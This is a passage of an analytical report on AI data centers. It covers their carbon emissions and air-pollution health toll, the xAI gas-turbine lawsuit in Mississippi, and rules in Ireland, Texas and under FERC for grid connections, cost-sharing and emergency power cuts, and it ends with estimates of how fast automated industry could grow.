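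No one has to buy the right to emit carbon dioxide or pollute local air unless a law requires it, so a family can lose clean air without anyone outbidding them for it. The European Union caps carbon dioxide from power plants and makes their owners buy permits, but most of the United States puts no price on these emissions. Tradable permits also suit carbon dioxide better than soot, because a country could meet a national cap on soot while one town's air got worse.

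### How much carbon dioxide data centers emit

Most published totals come from one multiplication:

emissions = electricity used × carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centers' emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year. This figure covers all their computing, not just AI, but excludes backup generators. In the IEA's central case, the total rises by almost 80% by 2030, to about 320 million tonnes. If AI grows faster, the total rises 2.5-fold.

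*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), a news story about a United Nations University study, gives emissions of 399 million tonnes for 2030, and WABE's version of the story gives 189 million for 2025. AFP's *Data centres emitting more CO2 than thought* (2026) reports the highest estimate, the insurer Allianz Trade's 286 million tonnes for 2025, which would more than double by 2030 if power grids got no cleaner.

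| Estimate | Recent year (million tonnes) | 2030 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, central case | 180 | about 320 |
| IEA, fast growth | 180 | about 450 |
| United Nations University | 189 | 399 |
| Allianz Trade, no cleaner grids | 286 | more than 570 |

The IEA and the university expect almost the same electricity use in 2030, so they must disagree about how clean it will be. The university's totals imply about 425 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in both years, while the IEA's imply a fall from about 430 grams to 340. Allianz's figure looks too high. Dividing it by the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 gives 590 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as in India, although most data centers are in countries with cleaner power. Allianz may have counted more electricity, or emissions from something besides power plants.

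Even careful researchers can get the emission rate badly wrong. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study of 403 very large sites, estimated in its draft that the sites emitted 45 million tonnes in the year to April 2025. The version published in *Nature Sustainability* puts the figure at 25.7 million, according to *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). Both versions put electricity use at 82 terawatt-hours, so the estimated emission rate must have dropped from about 550 grams per kilowatt-hour to 313.

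The lower rate, 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, fits the draft's list of fuels better. Gas supplied 38% of the electricity and coal 15%, and nearly all the rest came from nuclear and renewable plants. Gas plants emit roughly 430 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal plants about 1,000, so this mix would average about 316. The correction also changes how large data centers compare with the national average of 370 grams. In the draft, they ran on power 48% dirtier than average, but at 313 grams their power would be slightly cleaner.

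In another *Nature Sustainability* paper, Xiao and colleagues project that American AI servers will emit 24 to 44 million tonnes between 2024 and 2030. *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* (Marshall, 2025) equates this to adding 5 to 10 million cars. An American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so the range must be annual. It may already be too low. If AI uses about 62% of the 649 terawatt-hours that Berkeley Lab forecasts for American data centers in 2030, it would emit around 125 million tonnes that year at 313 grams per kilowatt-hour.

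None of these totals includes emissions from the factories that make the servers. Vanderbauwhede (2026) adds them in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* and finds that they raise the total considerably.

### Average, marginal and purchased power

Two analysts can also agree on the output and emissions of every power plant and still report different emissions for the same data center. Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 megawatts, with 600 from nuclear plants and wind farms that are already producing all they can and 400 from gas plants. It emits 172 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour. When a 100-megawatt data center opens, the gas plants produce 100 megawatts more, and emissions rise to 215 tonnes an hour.

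Average accounting assigns every customer the same emissions per unit of electricity. The data center uses an eleventh of the power, so it is assigned an eleventh of the emissions, or 19.5 tonnes an hour. Marginal accounting measures how much emissions rose when the data center opened, which was 43 tonnes an hour. Average accounting is a fair way to divide up a total, but marginal accounting is a better guide to whether a new data center will raise emissions. It is also harder to do, especially over several years. If the new demand leads somebody to build a wind farm, the long-run increase could be much smaller than 43 tonnes an hour.

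The Harvard team used average emission rates, while *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) used marginal rates for 13 regions. Its results for data centers opening between 2024 and 2030 work out to roughly 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above the national average.

Company reports often use a third method, based on certificates. A wind farm can sell one certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, separately from the electricity. A company that uses a million megawatt-hours from a grid emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour has "location-based" emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 90% of that electricity, it can report "market-based" emissions of 40,000 tonnes, even though the gas plants near its data center run as before.

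Google estimates that a median Gemini prompt causes 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, after accounting for the company's clean-energy purchases (Elsworth et al.). The prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, which would cause about 0.09 grams at the average emissions rate for American electricity.

How much a purchase helps depends on whether it adds clean power. A long contract can help a new solar farm get a bank loan, while buying a certificate from an old dam adds very little. According to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power contracts and have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants. A contract with an existing nuclear plant lowers world emissions only if the plant would otherwise have closed or produced less. Borenstein and McDermott cite a campaign group's finding that the biggest technology companies'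 electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025 and that they were missing their climate goals.

### How much of the carbon budget that takes

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that human activity will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, including emissions from deforestation. The university's estimate for data centers in 2025 is about 0.4% of that total, and Allianz's is 0.7%.

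People can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming passes 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. If data centers' emissions grow steadily from 189 million tonnes in 2025 to 399 million in 2030, they will total 1.3 billion tonnes from 2027 through 2030, or 0.9% of the remaining budget for 1.5°C. The budget for 2°C was 1,055 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project, and the same emissions would use about 0.1% of it.

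The size of the budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 30 billion for an 83% chance, which is less than the world emits in a year.

Data centers take up little of the room left for emissions, but so little remains that any growth leaves less for others. The university expects their annual emissions to be 210 million tonnes higher by 2030, an increase larger than the fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026, about 150 million tonnes. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, calculates in *Data Crunch* that because of AI, other American electricity users would have to make their emission cuts 60% deeper to meet the climate target that the Biden administration submitted in 2024. No law forces households or factories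 to make those cuts, so the extra carbon dioxide is more likely to add to warming, which will do the most harm to people in hot, poor countries who may hardly use AI.

### New gas plants and old coal plants

Gas supplies 40% of the electricity for American data centers and will probably supply most of the growth to 2030, according to a 2025 IEA analysis reported in The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025). A gas plant is easiest to attribute to AI when it serves one customer. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* mentions a large gas plant planned in Louisiana for a Meta data center.

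American developers have proposed 47 gigawatts of gas plants on data center sites, Kauf reports. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants could be running worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site that makes its own power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so these plants could supply about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. If the sites drew full power all year and their plants emitted 430 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would add 33 to 78 million tonnes a year. Sites draw less than full power on average, but small turbines tend to burn more gas per kilowatt-hour.

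Coal use is harder to attribute to data centers. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Health-Informed Computing* that data centers are already delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions, but they don't name any. Vanderbauwhede argues that power companies would be phasing out fossil fuels if they did not expect so much demand from AI. This is plausible, since an old plant earns more when power is scarce. But the Global Carbon Project attributes the 2025 jump in American coal use to expensive gas and cold weather, and expects coal use to fall in 2026. Blaming data centers for a late closure would require evidence that the owner would have closed the plant sooner without them.

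### From smokestacks to deaths

Han and colleagues' paper, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*, is the best-known attempt to estimate how many people die from air pollution caused by data centers. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate the pollution. If data centers use 5% of a grid region's electricity, they get 5% of the pollution from every power plant there. The researchers add diesel backup generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia the figure was about 7% in 2023, mostly from routine tests.
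2. Estimate where it goes. COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), calculates how much pollution from each source reaches each county.
3. Estimate illness and deaths. For fine particles, the model uses

   extra deaths = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−β × added particles)),

   where β is between 0.0064 and 0.0113 and the particles are in micrograms per cubic meter of air.
4. Put a dollar value on each death and illness, and add them up.

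In a county where 10,000 people die in a normal year, the formula gives 6 to 11 extra deaths if data centers add 0.1 micrograms of pollution per cubic meter of air, about 1% of the legal limit. The formula has no level below which pollution is safe, so it gives extra deaths even for a very small increase spread over millions of people.

The estimate for 2023 is about 430 deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs, or $47 per American household. Power plants account for more than 90% of the deaths and backup generators for the rest. The projection for 2028 is 705 to 1,262 deaths and $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in health costs, depending on how fast data centers grow. In the worst-affected counties, the cost per household is about seven times the national average. Several of these counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers across the border in Virginia.

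In 2023, the health cost was 3.8 cents for every kilowatt-hour data centers used. They paid about $15.1 billion for that electricity, so charging them for the damage would have raised their power bills by 44%. But they accounted for only 1.3% of the national health cost of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

These deaths are model estimates and can't be traced to individual people. Han and colleagues describe COBRA as a screening tool and warn against using their results to judge a particular project. A more serious problem is that the model's power plant emissions are based on rules in force in May 2018, so they may miss later changes. The paper also uses average accounting to attribute pollution to data centers, so its results don't predict how many deaths closing them would prevent.

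Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues provide a useful check on Han's estimate because they use marginal rates and the 2023 grid. Their estimate of local air pollution damage works out to roughly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of Han's. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates $25 billion of damage in 2025 (range $10 billion to $33 billion), but that includes climate damage. In a preliminary comparison, Muller finds this damage small relative to the productivity AI might add, but even if that is right, the people who benefit may not be the ones who breathe the polluted air.

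Where a company does its computing can substantially change how much the resulting air pollution harms people's health. Han and colleagues simulated moving work among one technology company's 13 American locations, assuming each could take on 50% more. Choosing locations to minimize health damage reduced that damage by 26%. Choosing them to minimize carbon dioxide increased it by 3%, because a power plant with low carbon emissions can still emit a lot of other pollution or be upwind of a city.

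Han's simulation suggests that developers could choose cleaner places for data centers. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that doing so would help little, because the amount of building accounts for 97% of the projected growth in pollution. But that figure shows only that developers are choosing places about as dirty as before, not that cleaner places would make little difference.

### The turbines in Southaven

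Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Its power comes from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In July 2025 the Mississippi environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines in Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. According to the complaint, they could emit an estimated 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. All the backup generators at northern Virginia's data centers together emit roughly 900 tons a year,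 according to Han and colleagues.

The true number of turbines may be higher. Stanciuc (2026) cites emails from regulators in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Scaling the estimate for 27 turbines up to 59 gives only about 3,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, so the alleged figure must also assume bigger or dirtier turbines.

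All these tonnages are estimates of what the turbines emit. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) offers evidence that turbines were running, but drone footage can't show what people nearby were breathing. Measuring that would require air monitors in the neighborhoods, with readings from before and after the turbines arrived.

The U.S. Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit on constitutional grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, describes the case as a test of who may enforce the law when regulators don't. By October 24 the department had also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution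 case against xAI*. On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the state had given xAI fair notice of its view but that this view did not bind the court, and that federal rules don't exempt the turbines as mobile sources. As of early November, she had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $45 million, about as much as a single megawatt of AI computing. A company in a hurry could decide that paying the fine is better than waiting. The total would be far higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation.

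Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents living within five miles of the site are Black. Nationally, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that data centers are not systematically located in poorer neighborhoods or ones with more non-White residents. But they looked at who lives near the data centers, and pollution from distant power plants affects other people.

### Emissions that AI might save

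AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA's 2025 analysis estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about four times what data centers would emit that year in its central case. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts the savings at around 5% of energy-related emissions. For example, AI can save about 10% of the energy a building's heating and cooling system uses by controlling it better, and 5% to 10% of a vehicle's fuel by improving routes and driving. It can also help find methane leaks at oil and gas sites.

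This estimate depends on wide adoption of AI, but the IEA sees no momentum towards that. The savings could be marginal without better data, equipment and skills. People might also cancel out the savings by changing their behaviour, for example by taking self-driving cars instead of buses.

In its 2026 update, the agency estimates the possible savings at 3% of the world's final energy use in 2035. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, which could cancel the savings even without counting the energy data centers use. Al Gore, quoted by Borenstein and McDermott, is more hopeful, citing the economist Nicholas Stern's prediction that AI will cut emissions by 6% to 9% by 2030. That is a lot to expect in four years, since most companies have yet to install the tools.

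Data centers' waste heat could replace some gas too. The IEA estimates that this heat could warm about 10% of European homes by 2030 if pipes connected the data centers to district heating systems.

Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, objects to counting these hoped-for savings against today's emissions. He was speaking in November 2026 at the launch of a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to run data centers on clean power and disclose more about their emissions. The timing supports him, because at the current rate the world will use up its carbon budget for 1.5°C around 2030, five years before the savings in the IEA's estimate.

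Most of the savings also do not depend on building the largest data centers. A program that adjusts a building's heating or plans a truck's route needs little computing compared with a chatbot, so a country could adopt such tools widely while charging the largest data centers for their emissions.

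## Rules that decide who gets electricity when it is short

Grid companies mostly hand out connections by queue, so even the richest company usually can't get one just by offering more money than its neighbors. Regulators decide which customers pay for new power lines, and grid operators have standing instructions about whom to disconnect in an emergency. Similar priority rules helped decide who ate during the 1943 Bengal famine, when many Calcutta workers had guaranteed food and villagers did not. Rules for allocating electricity could protect households from a much richer buyer or make them wait until that buyer has been served.

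### Who may connect

The simplest rule is to connect applicants in the order they apply. Suppose a substation has 100 megawatts to spare. A data center developer applies for all of it, and a month later a builder asks for 4 megawatts for 2,000 homes. The builder has to wait until the grid company strengthens the substation, which can take years, even if the data center ends up using only half of what it reserved. Housing projects in West London were delayed in much this way, in what is probably the best-documented case of homes waiting partly because of data centers.

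Homes that applied first would keep their place in the queue, so it has no built-in bias towards data centers. But large developers can afford to apply early and in several places at once. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) tries to reduce such requests. Anyone applying for more than 75 megawatts must disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that could replace this one, show control of the site, and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The fee alone won't deter many developers, because a 100-megawatt AI data center costs about $4 billion, 40,000 times the fee.

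Ireland has stricter rules because data centers there use so much of the supply. They accounted for 85% of the growth in national electricity demand from 2015 to 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the Irish energy regulator. In November 2021 the CRU told grid companies to offer data centers a connection only where that suited the needs of the electricity system. It said a moratorium would not be appropriate, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, concludes that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

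Data centers' electricity use kept rising anyway, probably because sites with older contracts were still filling up with servers. It grew by 10% in 2025, to 7.7 terawatt-hours, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, reports that homes used 28% of the country's metered electricity that year. If data centers' use kept growing by 10% a year and homes' use stayed the same, data centers would use more than homes in about two years.

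In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 rule with conditions that a developer can meet by spending money. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists them for data centers that want more than about 10 megawatts. The developer must provide new power plants that can run on demand, on or near the site, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data center's annual use. Grid companies must also consider whether the area is already short of capacity.

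A data center that drew a steady 100 megawatts would need about 270 megawatts of new wind turbines, if they produced 30% of their capacity on average. Those turbines may produce almost nothing on a still winter evening, so plants that can run on demand do more to protect other customers. New data centers also have to supply power to homes and businesses (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025). The policy covers only new applications from data centers (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025), so it doesn't apply to existing sites, which use 23% of Irish electricity.

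### The unfinished American rules

American regulators are still arguing over who may set such conditions, because a data center that connects to a regional grid involves both federal and state authority. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate power lines and wholesale markets, while the states oversee sales to homes and businesses.

In June 2026 FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones. Its order to PJM, the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests treating any new site of 50 megawatts or more as a large customer. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them coming from data centers. One Ohio utility told FERC that new customers would nearly triple its peak demand by 2032. The law firm Willkie explains in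 *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) that separate orders expose FERC to less litigation than a single national rule would.

PJM's independent market monitor proposed a queue in which large customers could not start up until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. PJM's board instead preferred to let them connect if they brought their own capacity or accepted power cuts on request. RTO Insider reports that the monitor complained to FERC, which rejected the complaint.

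FERC then rejected most of PJM's alternative too. In October, the commission found that the plan for cutting off large customers that lack matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study requests from power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

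PJM's capacity auction for the year starting June 2027 secured 6.6 gigawatts less than its reliability standard requires, according to a FERC order (2026). The standard includes a safety margin, so the shortfall makes blackouts more likely but not certain. PJM has more data centers than any other region in the country, yet it still has no approved general rule for making new data centers wait for power or cutting off their power before that of homes.

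New York took the simpler approach of banning construction of large data centers in the state for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the order by July 2026, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026). A ban gives existing customers the strongest protection against new demand, but it also stops projects that would have covered their own costs.

### Who pays for new lines and plants

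Suppose a data center needs a $200 million upgrade to the regional grid. If the utility spreads the cost across its 2 million customers, each will pay $100 over the life of the equipment, plus a share of the utility's profit on the upgrade. If the data center signs a contract to repay the whole sum, the other customers will pay nothing for it.

FERC wants PJM to publish the cost of upgrades like this and to draw up a standard repayment contract. The owner of the lines would have to subtract the payments from what it collects from everybody else, so that it could not recover the same money twice. But the order allows for existing deals and agreements that are close to signing, so developers who moved quickly may keep better terms than those who come later.

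In Texas, S.B. 6 makes large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid. It also ordered the state's utility commission to review how Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage lines. A large customer's share of that cost depends on how much power it draws at four moments of peak demand each year. A data center that normally uses 100 megawatts but drops to 20 at those moments pays as if it were a fifth of its size, and other customers make up the difference. But cutting back at those moments relieves the grid, so a fair method would probably still give some discount.

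Boak and Daly report that dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions have taken steps to make data centers pay for their electricity, including the cost of new plants and lines. In May 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to homes and small businesses.

### Who loses power first

When demand for electricity exceeds supply and a grid operator can't buy more, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, usually in rotation. This is called firm load shed, and it prevents the whole grid from collapsing.

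S.B. 6 gives ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, several ways to reduce large customers' demand.

- ERCOT can pay customers of 75 megawatts or more to cut back, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- After using nearly all the emergency services it can buy, ERCOT can have utilities order large customers with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their use. "Enough" means at least half of the site's demand.
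- Utilities must be able to cut off large customers during firm load shed if they connected after 2025. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

Suppose Texas is 2,000 megawatts short on a freezing evening, when each home draws 4 kilowatts. Utilities would have to disconnect 500,000 homes at a time. If they could take 1,500 megawatts of data centers off the grid, they would have to disconnect only 125,000 homes at a time.

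As written, the law requires less than this example suggests. Utilities must be able to cut off new data centers during firm load shed, but the law does not require every data center to lose power before any home does. Data centers that connected before 2026 are also exempt from the cut-off rule. And a data center that switches to diesel generators frees up electricity for its neighbors but pollutes their air for a few hours.

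Some developers put a data center beside a power plant and draw electricity directly from it, which could remove that plant's output from everyone else's supply. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved such a deal between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from the state's main grid operator, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid (ERCOT, 2026). White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) reports that a July ruling in another case went further, finding that regulators can order such a data center to cut more than its partner plant produces. For example, they could order a 500-megawatt data center beside a 300-megawatt plant to take all 500 megawatts of its demand off the grid.

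The closest thing to a test was Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. For three days, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order let ERCOT call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort. ERCOT told the owners to expect this in its *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026). Afterwards, ERCOT's chairman said that some data centers and cryptocurrency miners had voluntarily cut their electricity use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). This is encouraging, but the grid survived the storm, and owners may behave differently when an order would interrupt expensive work for days.

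By October 2026, Texas had not finished writing the detailed procedures for cutting demand. In a June presentation, *ERCOT Operations*, ERCOT manager Butler (2026) noted that the conditions for triggering a cut were not final. At an October workshop, *SB6 Large Load Curtailment* (2026), ERCOT was still going through draft rules on the order in which it would cut blocks of demand.

According to Matheson's *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections* (2025), a February 2025 draft policy from Ireland's regulator would have dropped mandatory emergency cuts for data centers that brought their own power plants or batteries, and the regulator also asked whether grid companies should have new powers to demand flexibility. The exemption makes sense if the plants start when needed, but if they fail in the same cold spell that strains the grid, other customers lose the protection of a mandatory cut.

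### Who pays if the data center never comes

Utilities have to build lines and plants years before a data center reaches full size. If the developer runs out of money or demand for AI falls, other customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody uses. S.B. 6 requires developers to show financial commitment, for example by depositing a set sum for each megawatt. A developer who withdraws gets the deposit back after paying any debts, so other customers' protection depends on which costs the contract counts as debts.

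A minimum bill gives more lasting protection. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so a data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still pays for 85. They also owe a fee if they cancel.

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center requests in central Ohio in 2023. After its data center tariff took effect, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, although some may have been real projects that moved elsewhere. Other customers still bear some risk, because a data center's obligation under the tariff ends after 12 years and a power line can last 40 years or more.

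| Rule | Who gets protection | Main gap | Test in a real shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish connection policy, December 2025 | All other customers, through new plants | Existing data centers keep their old terms | None yet, because the policy covers only new applications |
| Texas S.B. 6 | Homes and critical sites in an emergency | The cut-off rule covers only sites connected after 2025 | Voluntary cuts in January 2026, no known use of the new powers |
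| AEP Ohio tariff | Customers who would pay for unused equipment | Payments end after 12 years | None; an AI slump would be the more relevant test |
| FERC's orders of June 2026 | Other users of the regional grid | Final rules don't exist yet | None |

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House has asked companies to accept similar obligations voluntarily. Under its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), announced in March, companies promise to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay the full cost. They also promise to pay for new lines and to keep paying whether or not they use the power. Finally, they promise to hire and train local workers and, where possible, to make backup generators available during shortages.

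By October, more than 300 organizations had signed the ratepayer pledge, according to the White House. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but most are organizations that supply electricity. When the White House expanded the pledge in July, the signers included 55 utilities, 106 electricity cooperatives and 23 governors, all Republicans, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*.

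The pledge is not binding. A presidential proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) uses the word "guarantee", but the pledge commits companies only to "voluntarily negotiate" special rates with utilities and states. Households could rely on the promise once a regulator approved such a rate, because the company would then owe the money under the tariff. A US House committee has approved a bipartisan bill that would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades.

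In California, the industry opposes a bill to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that some of the companies fighting such state efforts had signed the pledge. A company could have honest objections to a bill's details, but if it also helps decide what counts as its share, it could keep its promise to pay that share while paying little.

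Energy market experts doubted from the start that the pledge would shield households (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*). One reason to agree is that a data center can pay for all its own electricity and still make everyone else's more expensive. In the earlier hot-afternoon example, the data center pays about $53,000 for its power that hour, while the other customers pay $309,000 more than before for theirs. A new power plant large enough to meet the data center's demand would prevent this, but only if it was running by the time the data center opened.

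President Trump predicts that bills will fall because companies will build more power plants than they need and sell the surplus electricity. There is no good evidence yet for or against this. The statistical studies of prices use data from before the pledge. The consulting firm ICF forecasts that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, but its forecast doesn't isolate the effect of data centers.

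Two months earlier, in January 2026, Microsoft had said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic is not among the pledge's listed signers, but in February it promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It also promised that, where new power plants were not yet running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the price increases its demand caused.

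Anthropic's last commitment addresses the problem in the hot-afternoon example, which the pledge mostly doesn't. But the commitment would be hard to carry out because researchers disagree about whether data centers have raised or lowered retail prices overall. Households would also find it hard to enforce, since it is a company's public statement.

### Would strict rules drive investment away?

The main objection to strict rules is that the money will go elsewhere. As Trump said when he urged governors and executives to win over their communities, "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it." Data center companies point to the taxes they pay, which can fund schools and reduce what homeowners owe. Supporters of fast construction also warn that a slowdown could hurt American growth and help China catch up in AI. If a project moves to a place with weaker rules, its new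 neighbors may be worse off than the old ones would have been.

Whether a rule drives developers elsewhere probably depends on the kind of rule. A 100-megawatt AI data center uses about $53 million of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its buildings and computers cost about $4 billion, or $800 million a year if they last five years. Raising its power price by 20% would therefore add only about 1% to its yearly costs, and few developers would move a project to avoid that. A year's wait for a connection could leave expensive computers idle or let a competitor get ahead. Developers will therefore probably tolerate rules about payment much better than queues or bans, and New York's moratorium is more likely to send projects elsewhere than Ohio's minimum bill is.

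Texas and Ireland both accept more data centers in return for some protection. Under S.B. 6, Texas regulators must support business development while keeping the grid reliable and limiting the cost of unused equipment. Ireland has moved from a near-ban towards conditions on new projects. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson, describes this as balancing security of supply, grid limits and emissions targets.

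### Who can change the rules

So far, politicians have good reason to listen to residents. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines and became an issue in the 2026 race for governor of Texas, even though the state had already passed S.B. 6. Voters can remove a governor or a legislator, but they have much less influence over FERC's commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, or over the staff who settle the technical details of a tariff.

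Under S.B. 6, when a data center wants to take power directly from an existing plant, the only parties to the case are the regulator, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies making the deal. Consumer groups can't join. If the regulator misses its deadline, the deal counts as approved, so households depend on the regulator to act in time on their behalf, even if it is understaffed or sympathetic to the companies.

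Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will have less reason to serve people when most tax revenue comes from AI rather than human work. These disputes don't show that this has happened, but data centers' tax payments are one way it could begin. Officials in a county that gets half its budget from data centers would hesitate to support a rule that cut the centers' power to keep homes warm. Written priorities help because officials adopt them before an emergency, though a later legislature can repeal them.

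Utilities can enforce many of these rules by cutting off a customer's power. They can't do that to a data center that generates all its own electricity and never joins the grid. Such a site would not take a place in the connection queue or use its neighbors' power lines, but it would still compete with those neighbors for gas and with utilities for turbines.

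## Estimates of how far automated industry could grow

A data center that makes its own electricity still depends on factory workers to build its turbines and chips. If robots did that work and also built more robots, industry could expand much faster than data centers do now. Researchers have estimated how fast, and simple physics indicates when that growth would conflict with people's need for land, air and a livable climate.

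### Factories that build factories

A company today gains little from a second factory if it can't find workers for it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear once AI could replace human guidance and robots could replace manual labor. Factories could then make the parts, machines and robots for more factories.

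They illustrate this with automated factories that can build an equal number of new ones in two years. Owners use 75% of the factories for this and the rest to make other goods. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so

doubling time = 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75 ≈ 2.5 years.

After 20 years there would be about 270 times as many factories. The two-year figure is based on how long it now takes to build power plants and high-tech factories, usually one to three years.

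MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually be much faster, and point out that a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week. The comparison is weak, because flies eat ready-made food, while industry has to mine and smelt its materials. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that humanity's doubling time fell from 250,000 years under foraging to about 1,000 under farming and 15 under industry. Manufactured labor could start another such era, but three eras are too few to support a confident extrapolation.

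### What industrial accounts imply

The physicist Damon Binder tried to replace the two-year guess with data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder started with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Aluminum makers, for example, buy ore, electricity and machining. Binder then added the equipment each industry needs, replaced the workers with robots and computers, and calculated how fast the system could copy itself.

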